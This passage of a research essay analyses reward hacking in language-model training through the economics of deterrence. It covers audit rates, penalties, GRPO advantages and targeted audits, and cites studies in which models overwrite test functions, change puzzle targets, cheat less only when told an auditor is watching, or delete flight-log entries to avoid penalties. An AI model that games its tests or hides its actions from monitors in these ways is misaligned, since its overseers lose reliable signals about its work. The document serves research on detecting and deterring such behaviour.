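Fines also have a ceiling, since nobody can pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) show in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people. Some training methods also cap a penalty's effect, because they divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If one attempt in a group of eight is penalized and the other seven earn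 equal rewards, the penalized attempt's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 5 or 50, so increasing the penalty has almost no effect.

Mistakes weaken deterrence too. Let a be the chance that an inspected offender escapes the fine, and b the chance that an inspected honest person has to pay it. People then offend when

g > (1 − a − b)pF,

because honesty no longer guarantees safety. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, deterrence drops by 30 percent. A larger fine can make up for this, but it also falls on honest people. In training, a fine on an honest repair teaches the model to avoid that repair.

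*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) calculates the best compromise when a false accusation does harm that grows with the square of the penalty. Let e be the share of cases in which an audit would wrongly accuse someone, c the cost of an audit, and κ the weight on the harm. Among policies that just deter gaming, the best penalty is

√(2(e + c) / (κe)).

This formula does not include the possible gain from gaming, so the best response to a larger gain is to check more often and keep the penalty the same. A private firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations would instead choose the largest penalty allowed and the fewest checks.

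Setting the maximum fine for every offence also removes the incentive to choose a lesser one. In Hylton's example, a purse snatcher who faces execution for either theft or murder may as well kill the victim to make the theft easier. If special-casing the tests and tampering with the scoring script both carry the maximum fine, the coding agent has no reason to prefer special-casing, the milder hack. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a government can also protect victims by investigating worse crimes more thoroughly, which raises p for those crimes alone.

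Offenders respond to what they believe their chance of being caught is, which may differ from the actual chance. In a longer treatment of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell list imperfect knowledge of sanctions among the extensions of the theory. A policy in training does not need a belief about the chance of being caught, but it learns only from the audits that happen. If developers audit 2 percent of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one audit. If they audit 20 percent, that chance rises to 83 percent.

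### Testing the trade in training

Wang, Du and colleagues tested Becker's prediction in their rent-seeking testbed, using the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. They audited each attempt with probability p. An attempt that escaped the audit received its proxy reward, and an audited attempt received

gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ).

An audit therefore replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward, which removed any rent, and fined rent above a tolerance τ. The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent among responses from before reinforcement learning, so the fine applied only to unusually large rents.

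They paired audit rates (p) of 2, 5 and 20 percent with fines (F) of 50, 20 and 5 per unit above the tolerance, so pF was always 1. A response 0.4 units above the tolerance would lose 20 units if audited in the first condition and 2 in the last, but the expected fine was 0.4 in both. They chose pF = 1 after short pilot runs because it was the only one of the three values tried that removed a substantial part of the rent. It closed 44 percent of the gap between training without audits and training on the gold reward alone.

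The gold reward was now part of the training signal, so it could no longer serve as a neutral measure of quality. Wang, Du and colleagues instead had two judge models compare each trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained policy. Each condition had three runs, except training on the gold reward alone, which had two.

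| Condition | Share audited | Fine | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | None | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward alone | 100% | None | 0.757 | −0.26 |

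The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95 percent interval 0.016 to 0.065). Becker's model predicts no increase. The rarest audits were barely better than none, and most of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2 to 5 percent.

The capture index, the share of the proxy gain not backed by true quality, fits Becker's model better. Audits at 2 percent halved it, about the same reduction as audits at 5 percent. The rare, severe audits evidently deterred rent, but the judges saw little improvement in the answers. But the index is harder to interpret here than in the earlier runs, because audits reward the policy partly for its gold score.

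### Noise in the training signal

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to less noise in training. To see why noise matters, consider the average reward for a response under their rule:

proxy reward − p × rent − pF × (rent above τ).

With pF fixed at 1, the average fine is the same at every audit rate. In the basic policy-gradient method, the average update depends only on average rewards, so a learner that averaged over unlimited samples would respond to the fine as Becker predicts.

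Real training estimates that average from a limited number of attempts. For a response one unit above the tolerance, the standard deviation of the fine is 7 units when audits cover 2 percent of attempts and 2 units when they cover 20 percent. Each training step used 512 attempts, and at the start only about a tenth of responses exceeded the tolerance, so a 2 percent audit rate would have produced roughly one fine per step and a 20 percent rate roughly ten smaller fines. The lowest advantage any response received was −28.7 with rare audits, −7.5 with frequent audits and −1.3 with no audits, so a few fined responses could dominate an update.

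A policy in training can therefore behave as if the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty, even if it has no preference about risk. If noise is the cause, larger batches should narrow the gap. A training step with 2 percent audits would need about 12 times as many attempts as one with 20 percent audits to average out the noise in the fine equally well. Wang, Du and colleagues did not vary the batch size this way.

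More frequent audits also give the policy more gold rewards to learn from (the p × rent term in the formula), which could explain their effect without deterrence. To separate the two, Wang, Du and colleagues ran audits at 5 percent without fines. This raised the win rate by 0.014 over no audits, compared with 0.043 when the same audits carried fines, so they conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

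That conclusion is fair for audits at 5 percent, but it does not fully explain why a 20 percent audit rate works better than a 2 percent rate. If the benefit of extra gold rewards grew in proportion to the audit rate, at about 0.003 per percentage point, it would add about 0.05 between 2 and 20 percent, which is more than the whole observed difference of 0.042. The benefit must grow more slowly at higher rates, because training on the gold reward alone added only 0.091, but it could still account for much of the difference. Running the control without fines at 2 and 20 percent also would show how much.

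The experiment is evidence against setting a huge penalty and rarely checking. However, it covers only one expected fine and one pair of small models, so the best audit rate could be quite different for other fines or models.

### Random and targeted audits

The audits were random in all the conditions along the pF = 1 line. Wang, Du and colleagues also tried a targeted rule, which selected a response for audit when the Qwen reward model's score exceeded the score from another family's reward model by more than a set threshold. They chose the threshold so that the rule would select 5 percent of the starting model's responses. As training changed the policy, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2 percent.

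The win rate was 0.731 with targeted audits and 0.709 with random audits at 5 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.053, so the difference could be due to chance. The gain per thousand audits was 0.0028 for random audits and 0.0026 for targeted ones, and Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that the two are equally efficient.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to targeting, because additional audits bring diminishing returns. Random audits at 20 percent gained only 0.0008 per thousand and reached a lower win rate than targeted audits, despite using 2.4 times as many checks. At 8.2 percent, random audits would probably have scored about 0.71, still below targeted audits. One practical advantage of random audits is that the number of checks stays fixed as the policy changes.

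Targeting also gives the policy a threshold to stay under. Economists look for this behaviour in tax records by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Wang, Du and colleagues adapted this method by plotting the number of responses at each level of disagreement between the two reward models. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and compared it with the count just below the threshold.

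Under targeted audits, 3.7 percent more responses fell in that range than the curve predicted, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits. The interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, narrowly includes zero. The rising audit rate also shows that the policy was not evading audits on a large scale. This is weak evidence of evasion, but there would be more opportunity to learn it in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

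### Telling a finished model that someone will check

A trained model can respond to an audit that developers have only announced. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested this with 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Each model made 60 attempts with instructions saying that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards, and 60 without that notice.

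| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti preregistered their analysis for five of these models, all except Gemini and Kimi. Across those five, the notice lowered the odds of cheating by 40 percent, but the result was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. Among the models that cheated, GPT-5.6 and Kimi responded clearly to the notice, while the other three hardly changed.

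The models' stated motives did not predict how they responded to the risk of being caught. In a separate questionnaire, Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses and then offered them shortcuts at work. DeepSeek gave the risk of getting caught as its main reason for refusing in 17 answers, and Qwen did so in 36. GPT-5.6 never did, and mostly cited honesty or harm to others. Yet only GPT-5.6 cheated less when it expected an auditor.

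The notice said there would be a review but mentioned no penalty, so the experiment tests the effect of being certain to be caught but doesn't compare it with the effect of a larger penalty. The notice may also have worked partly by suggesting that the designers cared about the rules. A sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it eliminated cheating in all 280 further attempts, with no auditor involved. This agrees with earlier evidence that many models cheat less once the instructions make clear what they may do.

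An announced punishment also has little effect if nobody reports the offence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which some offences carried sanctions. In one study, agents reported few crimes, and both versions with sanctions had more crime than the version without. A later study let agents report crimes from anywhere, and reports became more common. A version that signed every action, so that a report always came with proof, then had less crime in four of five paired runs than a version that relied on witnesses.

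The probability of punishment is the probability of a report times the probability of proof, so if 95 percent of offences go unreported, even perfect proof cannot raise it above 5 percent. The study does not show whether the agents responded to the proof or to the wording of their instructions, because the instructions described proof as certain in one version and only possible in the other.

### Do models work out the incentives for themselves?

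In Becker's model, offenders know what each choice is worth. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether language models can work out what each choice is worth from a description of the audit rule. They studied honest explanation rather than reward hacking. A model answered a question and then rated from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. An auditor checked a few of these ratings, each time changing the rated part several times and counting how often the answer changed.

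The penalty was the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. The measurement is noisy, so even an honest rating of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, when the auditor checks it.

If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid this penalty by rating everything 0, because then nothing gets checked. If the auditor picks parts at random instead, rating everything 0 raises the average penalty to 0.33. The model then does better by being honest than by concealing, even though the penalty and the number of audits are the same.

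Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a list of possible reports and told them to maximise their expected reward. When the list showed each report's expected reward, the models nearly always chose concealment under the first rule and honesty under the second. When they had to infer the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even when it had the highest expected reward. In repeated games with feedback, the models' behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, more clearly in the two strongest models.

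The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model only had to pick the largest number on a list. The second matters more for deterrence, because it means a developer who announces an audit rate and a fine cannot assume that a model will calculate the expected penalty and act on it. More capable models may do so more reliably.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also prove that the auditor can make honesty better than complete concealment by reserving only part of the budget for random checks. In their data, 10 percent was almost always enough, but the required share depends on how noisy the checks are. If two parts out of five each change the answer half the time and the others never do, their formula gives 45 percent.

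### Offenders who lower their own risk

In the formulas so far, the developer sets p, but an agent that can hide its actions also influences it. In a collection of 8,993 synthetic tasks, each task states exactly how its reward works, and only some include oversight. In one task, an AI pilots a drone through a burned warehouse and earns 1 point for every hot spot it records. It can create hot spots with a welding torch, but it loses 100 points if the flight log shows that it used the torch. It can also delete entries from the log.

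A penalty of 100 would deter any agent that could not change the log, but an agent that deletes the entry avoids the penalty, however large it is.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to hack on tasks without oversight, then tested it on tasks with a stated threat of punishment, where a successful hack required evading oversight. The training raised its success rate on these tasks from 23 to 50 percent. All the tasks had a similar structure, which may have made the habit transfer more easily than it would between real jobs. The experiment did not vary the probability of detection and the penalty separately, so it does not show which deters more.

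### When the auditor also learns

Severe penalties can have a further side effect if the auditor is a model that earns rewards of its own. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a solver that can work honestly or cheat and an auditor that can check or not. Let G be the solver's extra gain from cheating, and L what it loses when the auditor catches it. Honest work is better when

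audit rate × L > G,

which is Becker's condition again. The auditor earns B for catching a cheat, pays c for each audit and pays m for wrongly flagging honest work. Auditing is worthwhile when

B − c > honest share × (B + m).

The two conditions pull against each other. If the solver is always honest, audits only cost the auditor something, so it stops checking. The solver then gains by cheating, which makes audits worthwhile again, and that makes honesty worthwhile again. When G is positive but smaller than L and catching a cheat pays more than an audit costs, no combination of fixed choices is stable. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which

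honest share = (B − c)/(B + m) and audit rate = G/L.

The solver's penalty L appears only in the second formula, so a larger penalty makes auditing rarer without reducing cheating. For example, if G is 0.5, B is 1, and c and m are both 0.2, raising L from 1 to 5 cuts the share of attempts the auditor checks from 50 to 10 percent, but the solver is still honest two-thirds of the time. Raising the auditor's reward B from 1 to 5 would increase the honest share to 92 percent.

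Agarwal, Lin and colleagues add that models that adjust gradually may never settle at this equilibrium. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training in response to what the two models do. On programming tasks with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, this method led to up to 52 percent fewer confident wrong answers than their best alternatives.

### Committing to an audit rule

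A developer can avoid this problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, as Wang, Du and colleagues did. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to choose such a rule when people may lie to claim a benefit. Each possible claim k has a payment, an audit probability and a penalty, so a false claim is worth

payment(k) − audit probability(k) × penalty(k).

Liars choose whichever claim has the highest value on this formula. Das, Yu and Zhang prove that the value of the best lie is a threshold. Everyone whose honest payment is above it tells the truth, and everyone below it lies. Auditing one claim more heavily therefore helps only until another lie becomes the best one, much as the coding agent moves to the next exploit when one is blocked.

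They give an efficient method for finding an audit rule as close to the best as desired, and they show that a best rule may not exist. In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1, a false high claim pays 2, and the penalty is 4. At an audit rate of 25 percent, lying and honesty are both worth 1. The model assumes that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor, so the rate has to be above 25 percent. For any such rate, a slightly lower one that is still above 25 percent works as well and costs less, so no rate is the best.

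In this model, increasing the penalty can never hurt the auditor, as Becker's argument implies. With a penalty of 40 in the example, an audit rate just above 2.5 percent would be enough. However, the model assumes that audits never accuse an honest person and that everyone responds perfectly to expected payoffs. These assumptions remove two of the main reasons for moderate penalties.

Das, Yu and Zhang also prove, under certain assumptions, that an auditor gains nothing by adjusting audit rates to the claims people make rather than fixing the rates in advance. One assumption is that no single person's claim noticeably changes the overall pattern of claims. That is reasonable for thousands of separate benefit applicants, but a policy in training produces every attempt itself, so the whole pattern changes when the policy does, as happened when the targeted audits rose from 5 to 8.2 percent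 of attempts.

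## Where should a limited number of checks be spent during training?

The targeted audits in the rent-seeking experiment checked responses on which two reward models disagreed. A developer could instead check the attempts that training is about to reinforce most. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the same hack can be reinforced strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on how the other attempts scored.

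### How group-relative training treats a rare pass

The best-known of these methods is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a verifier or reward model scores each answer. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, as in the earlier example with 16 attempts, but also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.

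In that example, the one attempt that copied a stored answer beat the group's average by 0.94. The standard deviation of the 16 rewards is 0.25, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.94/0.25 = 3.75. When the only rewards are pass and fail, and k of the K attempts pass,

advantage of a pass = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of a pass without the division (rewards 1 and 0) |
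|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A hack is reinforced almost seven times as strongly when it is the only attempt to pass as when it is one of twelve that pass. Most of this difference comes from subtracting the average, because a pass is closer to the average when most attempts pass. The division widens the gap further.

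Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division and calls the resulting method Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the division weights a small improvement on a prompt with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.1 for one it solves one time in 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the division reduces the weight of questions that nearly every attempt gets wrong, where the few correct answers may be the most useful to learn from. The division also gives a rare hack the same extra weight as a rare correct answer.

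### Two environments with a cheap strong verifier

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of strong checks in GRPO. They used two environments where they could label every attempt, so they knew the true hack rate even when the training program received only a few of the labels.

The LeetCode environment comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model solves programming problems and can pass by writing its own version of run_tests, the function the weak verifier runs. One of Deng and colleagues' setups allows the same hack. The strong verifier is the problem's real test suite. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 16 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. A pass earned a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5.

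The other environment is Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which the model can rewrite both the puzzle and its test. Li and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which usually hacks by changing the target. For example, if asked to make 64 from 3, 5 and 8, it might write 3 + 5 + 8 and change the target to 16 instead of finding (3 + 5) × 8. Khalifa and colleagues had found that this model changed the target in all of its hacks, while a larger model first trained on examples that included some cheating almost always rewrote the test. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target. In this environment, a pass earned a reward of 1.2 and an ordinary failure earned 0.2.

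In both environments, Li and colleagues took a partly trained model that hacked in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for 40 more steps under different audit rules. Only attempts that passed the weak verifier could be audited.

### Cancelling a hack or reversing it

An audit rule has to specify which passes to check and what reward a caught hack receives. The obvious choice is to give it the same reward as a failure. Suppose a LeetCode group contains four hacks and twelve failures. Before an audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.68. If the audit lowers the hacks' rewards from 3.5 to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The group then neither encourages nor discourages hacking, while hacks in unaudited groups are still reinforced in full.

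Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack a reward as far below failure as a pass is above it:

penalised reward = 2 × failure reward − pass reward.

In LeetCode this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. Each hack in the example then has an advantage of −1.68 and each failure has +0.56, which exactly reverses the original push. Because the division limits the effect of a larger penalty, any reward below 0.5 would do nearly the same in this group. In one run, a penalised reward of −0.25 also eliminated hacking.

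Treating hacks as failures works better in a group that also contains correct answers, because the hacks then score below the group's average. It works worst on problems the model cannot yet solve without hacking.

Li and colleagues audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked a set share of all the passes in the batch (33 percent in LeetCode and 28 percent in Countdown-Code). If the next group was too large for the remaining budget, they audited it with a probability chosen to keep the average number of checks on target.

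Suppose six groups of 16 attempts have 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12 passes, and all 30 passes are hacks. Without audits, the hacks' advantages add up to +36.1. With ten checks, the developers could audit every pass in the four groups with the fewest passes, or they could give each group a one-in-three chance of an audit, which also uses ten checks on average.

| Which groups the developers audit | Total if caught hacks count as failures | Total if caught hacks get −2.5 |
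|---|---|---|
| Random, one chance in three | +24.1 | +12.0 |
| Fewest passes first | +14.5 | −7.2 |

The total becomes negative only when fewest-first audits are combined with the penalty. If random audits reach a share p of groups like these, the penalty leaves 1 − 2p of the original push, so random audits would have to reach more than half of the groups to reverse it.

Li and colleagues prove that checking the groups with the fewest passes first gives the lowest total among rules that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is never worth more in a group with more passes, which may not hold if groups with many passes contain a much larger share of hacks. In 72 snapshots of the two environments, each scored in two ways, this rule was the best of these rules in 123 of 144 cases and very close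 to the best in the rest.

### Targeted and random audits in training

In LeetCode, Li and colleagues compared the rule with two kinds of random audit that used the same penalty and also checked a third of the passes. The hack rates below are from the last ten of the 40 steps. Each rule had three runs, and there was one run without audits.

| Audit rule | Hack rate | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
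| Random single attempts | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

With the fewest-first rule, hacking nearly disappeared within about ten steps. This rule also used about half as many checks as random audits, because the budget is a share of all passes and the number of passes falls when hacking does. With random audits, there was a growing number of hacks to check.

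Checks chosen by the rule also caught hacks more often. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of them caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent of checks on random groups. That is only about 30 percent more, so much of the rule's benefit probably came from catching hacks that were about to be strongly reinforced.

The penalty for caught hacks mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes in every step but counted caught hacks as failures instead of applying the penalty, the hack rate was 46 percent, no better than the 42 percent from auditing eight random groups. With the penalty, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes brought the hack rate to 0.04 percent.

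Even checking every pass did not reliably stop hacking when caught hacks counted as failures. Three such runs ended with hack rates of 1, 8 and 21 percent, while three with the penalty ended at zero. One likely reason is that an answer can both solve the problem and replace run_tests. Such an answer counts as correct, so its reward reinforces replacing run_tests.

The same habit makes the hack rate under random audits misleadingly low. By the end of training with random group audits, 84 to 95 percent of answers defined their own run_tests, but many of them also contained a correct solution. On new problems, these models hacked 2 percent of the easiest third and 32 percent of the hardest third, although more than 90 percent of their answers to both defined run_tests. The rates differed because the honest part of the answer failed more often on the harder problems. Among models trained with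 the fewest-first rule, at most 0.4 percent of answers defined their own run_tests.

On new LeetCode problems, accuracy was about the same under both rules, with differences of −1.3, +1.5 and −0.7 percentage points. The result in Countdown-Code was clearer, but there was only one run with random group audits. Hacking ended at 50 percent with random groups and 0.08 percent with the fewest-first rule, and accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points higher with the fewest-first rule. A model that replaces the target in Countdown-Code gives up on the puzzle, whereas in LeetCode it can hack the test and still attempt the problem. This may be why hacking reduced accuracy only in Countdown-Code.

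### Predicting whether an audit rule will work

Li and colleagues also tried to predict a run's final hack rate before training. They took about 1,000 prompts, sampled answers from the starting model, applied the audit rule and added up the hacks' advantages, much as in the six-group example. They predicted a rate below 2 percent if the total was negative and at least 10 percent if it was positive.

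The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues had recorded it in advance for 16 of these, and it was right in 13 of those 16. The other three ended between 2 and 10 percent, on the side nearer the prediction. These are good results for such a simple calculation, but all the runs came from two environments and closely related audit rules, and Li and colleagues did not compare the calculation with a simpler way of predicting.

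The sign of the total was more informative than its size. Li and colleagues designed another rule that could audit part of a group and produced a lower total than the fewest-first rule. But in a LeetCode run that started after hacking had become more common, it ended at 48 percent hacking, compared with 31 percent for the fewest-first rule. The total measures how strongly training pushes each hack, but not how a change to one answer affects the model's other answers.

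Checking the groups with the fewest passes first may help less if a developer starts auditing late. In runs that treated caught hacks as failures, hacking spread to easier problems or problems with many passes, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to more than 80 percent. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than random groups did. In runs with the penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread this way.

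### How few checks are enough?

The fewest-first rule stopped working when the budget was too small. In LeetCode, checking 20 percent of passes brought hacking to 0.3 percent or less in two runs, but checking 10 percent left it at 40 and 45 percent. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a correction based on partial audits reduces wrongly accepted answers if it outweighs the push toward those answers from the weak verifier's reward.

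Moya and colleagues' method adds a separate correction to the model's update instead of penalising caught hacks through the reward. Li and colleagues tried an adapted version in Countdown-Code, and hacking rose to 65 percent. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Moya and colleagues' guarantees do not cover the adaptation, and the original reduced errors in their own experiments, including one with a language model.

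By Becker's argument, a larger penalty should make up for fewer checks. When Li and colleagues checked 10 percent of passes and lowered a caught hack's reward from −2.5 to −11.5, the hack rate fell to about 2 percent midway through the run but was back at 10 percent by the end. When they continued the run, it reached 45 percent within ten steps. When they instead multiplied the audit's effect on the advantages by 3.1 after the division, the hack rate fell to 0.04 percent with only 456 checks. Each test was a single run.

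Random audits can also suppress hacking if the penalty grows as checks become rarer. Li and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code without the division. They checked 28 percent of passes at random and gave each caught hack a reward of 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.9, so that a hack's average reward was −0.8, the same as if they had checked every pass. Hacking fell below 1 percent in all three runs. However, the models' solve rates on new problems were 6 to 12 percentage points lower than those of models trained with the fewest-first rule.

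The average update did not cause this loss. Checking every pass with the same average penalty produced models within about two points of the fewest-first rule, which used only 28 percent as many checks. Another random method, which scaled up the correction to a whole group's advantages, also lost 8 to 12 points. When Li and colleagues used that method but audited groups with few passes more often, most of the loss disappeared in the one run they tried. These results fit the explanation that noise made rare, severe audits work poorly in the rent-seeking experiment. They also show that a noisy penalty can stop a hack and still harm honest work.

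Restoring the division by the group's standard deviation made the random method much worse, with hacking at 19 percent in one run. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. The caught hack's advantage falls to −2.42, close to the lowest value possible in a group of eight. But its low reward also lowers the group's average, so the three uncaught hacks still have an advantage of +0.59 each.

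Better targeting could reduce the number of checks further. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested a rule that had the true label of every attempt and used its checks where they would change the advantages most. In Countdown-Code, this rule matched the fewest-first rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403. Developers don't have those labels, but using a low-compute monitor to flag likely hacks might achieve part of that reduction.

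### Why did random audits do as well elsewhere?

Wang, Du and colleagues concluded that random and targeted audits were equally efficient, which seems to conflict with these results. One difference is that their targeted audits looked for disagreement between two reward models, which suggests that a score is wrong but not how strongly training will reinforce the response. The number of passes in a group measures the likely reinforcement directly, and in LeetCode it also happened to be a fair guide to where the hacks were.

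The rewards also differed. A reward model gives a continuous score rather than a pass or fail, and nearly every response can contain a little rent, so no response stands out as much as a lone pass among 15 failures. The closest equivalent of the fewest-first rule would be to audit the responses that most outscored the others in their group, which Wang, Du and colleagues did not try.

Their training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same as GRPO without the division, apart from a constant factor (8/7 for their groups of eight). A response that stands out therefore gets less extra weight than in standard GRPO. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, because the fewest-first rule also eliminated hacking in Countdown-Code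 without the division. But Li and colleagues did not run ordinary random audits without the division, so the advantage of targeting over random audits could still be smaller in that setting.

The size of the expected penalty may matter too. With a third of passes checked at random in LeetCode, a hack earns 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.5 on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5. Hacking therefore still earns more on any problem the model cannot solve, so Becker's model predicts that these random audits should fail. Wang, Du and colleagues chose a fine large enough for random audits to remove a substantial part of the rent, which left less for targeting to add. However, the expected penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues got mixed results when they raised the random penalty until hacking no longer earned more on average than honest failure. This suppressed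 hacking in Countdown-Code without the division, but not consistently in LeetCode. There, with 40 percent of passes checked and a reward of −11.5 for a caught hack, hacking persisted in both runs with random group audits and in one of two runs with random single attempts.

The two studies also emphasised different outcomes. Wang, Du and colleagues compared how often judges preferred the trained model's answers. Li and colleagues also found no clear advantage for targeting on the nearest LeetCode equivalent, accuracy on new problems. The capture index, which is closer to a hack rate, was lower with targeted audits. This is consistent with the LeetCode hack rates, but the targeted audits also checked more responses.

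### If the strong verifier makes mistakes

Li and colleagues assumed a strong verifier that is always right. It also needed few resources to run in their environments, so they limited the number of checks by choice. They have not tested the rule with a resource-intensive or unreliable verifier, with models above four billion parameters, or for more than 40 steps at a time apart from a short continuation.

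If the strong verifier misses one kind of hack, no number of checks will discourage that hack. Auditing may help it spread, because once the other hacks are gone, the missed hack is more likely to be the only response in its group that passes and so get the largest advantage. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, some models learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws. Developers might not notice, because ordinary training generally doesn't provide enough information to detect wrongly accepted answers, as Moya and colleagues show.

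The fewest-first rule is particularly vulnerable to a verifier that mislabels correct answers as hacks. If one attempt in 16 solves a hard problem without hacking, its advantage should be +3.75. If the strong verifier wrongly flags it as a hack, the penalty changes the advantage to −3.75, and training pushes the model away from the only correct solution it found. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 37 to 45 percent of the passes that the rule checked were genuine. A strong verifier that wrongly rejected one correct answer in 20 would have penalised about two correct answers in every 100 checks, often on the problems where correct answers were rarest.

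The strong verifier also has to test for what the designers want. Audits that ran only a fuller test suite would penalize special-casing but not copying, which would then be the coding agent's best exploit.

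## What makes honest work the best route again?

If the developers discover that the coding agent has been altering its scoring script, they can fix the flaw by making the script read-only. They can also leave the flaw in place and either penalise the attempts in which a monitor detects tampering or discard those attempts from training. Another option is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task cannot be done, so that it can get some reward on tasks where honest work gets none.

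In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) works out the conditions under which repairs, penalties and rewards for reporting succeed. Hochberg models training as a form of natural selection, in which a behaviour becomes more common as long as it earns more than the average. Hochberg acknowledges that the conditions have not yet been tested on language models.

### When the agent doubts that a task can be done

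Some tasks in the model have no legitimate solution. Let w be the probability, in the agent's judgement, that the current task is one of them. The agent's choices then have these expected payoffs:

honest work = (1 − w)(1 − e)

cheating = 1 − d − k

report = r[1 − σ(1 − w)].

Honest work earns 1 at a cost of e if the task is solvable, and nothing if it is not. Cheating costs k and earns 1 unless the monitor detects it, which it does with probability d. Reporting that the task cannot be done earns r, unless the task was solvable and the developers checked the report. They check a share σ of reports.

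With the invented values e = 0.3, k = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| Developers' response | Honest work | Cheating | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7(1 − w) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Repair the flaw | 0.7(1 − w) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Penalise detected cheating | 0.7(1 − w) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Penalise, and pay 0.5 for reports, checking 20% | 0.7(1 − w) | 0.45 | 0.4 + 0.1w |

Without a penalty, cheating is the best choice on every task. With the penalty, honest work is better until w, the agent's probability that a task is impossible, exceeds about 0.36. If the agent cannot tell the tasks apart, w is the share of impossible tasks in training. It works honestly on every task if 30 percent are impossible, but cheats on every task if 40 percent are, including the 60 percent it could have solved. Removing impossible tasks from training can therefore reduce cheating on the solvable ones.

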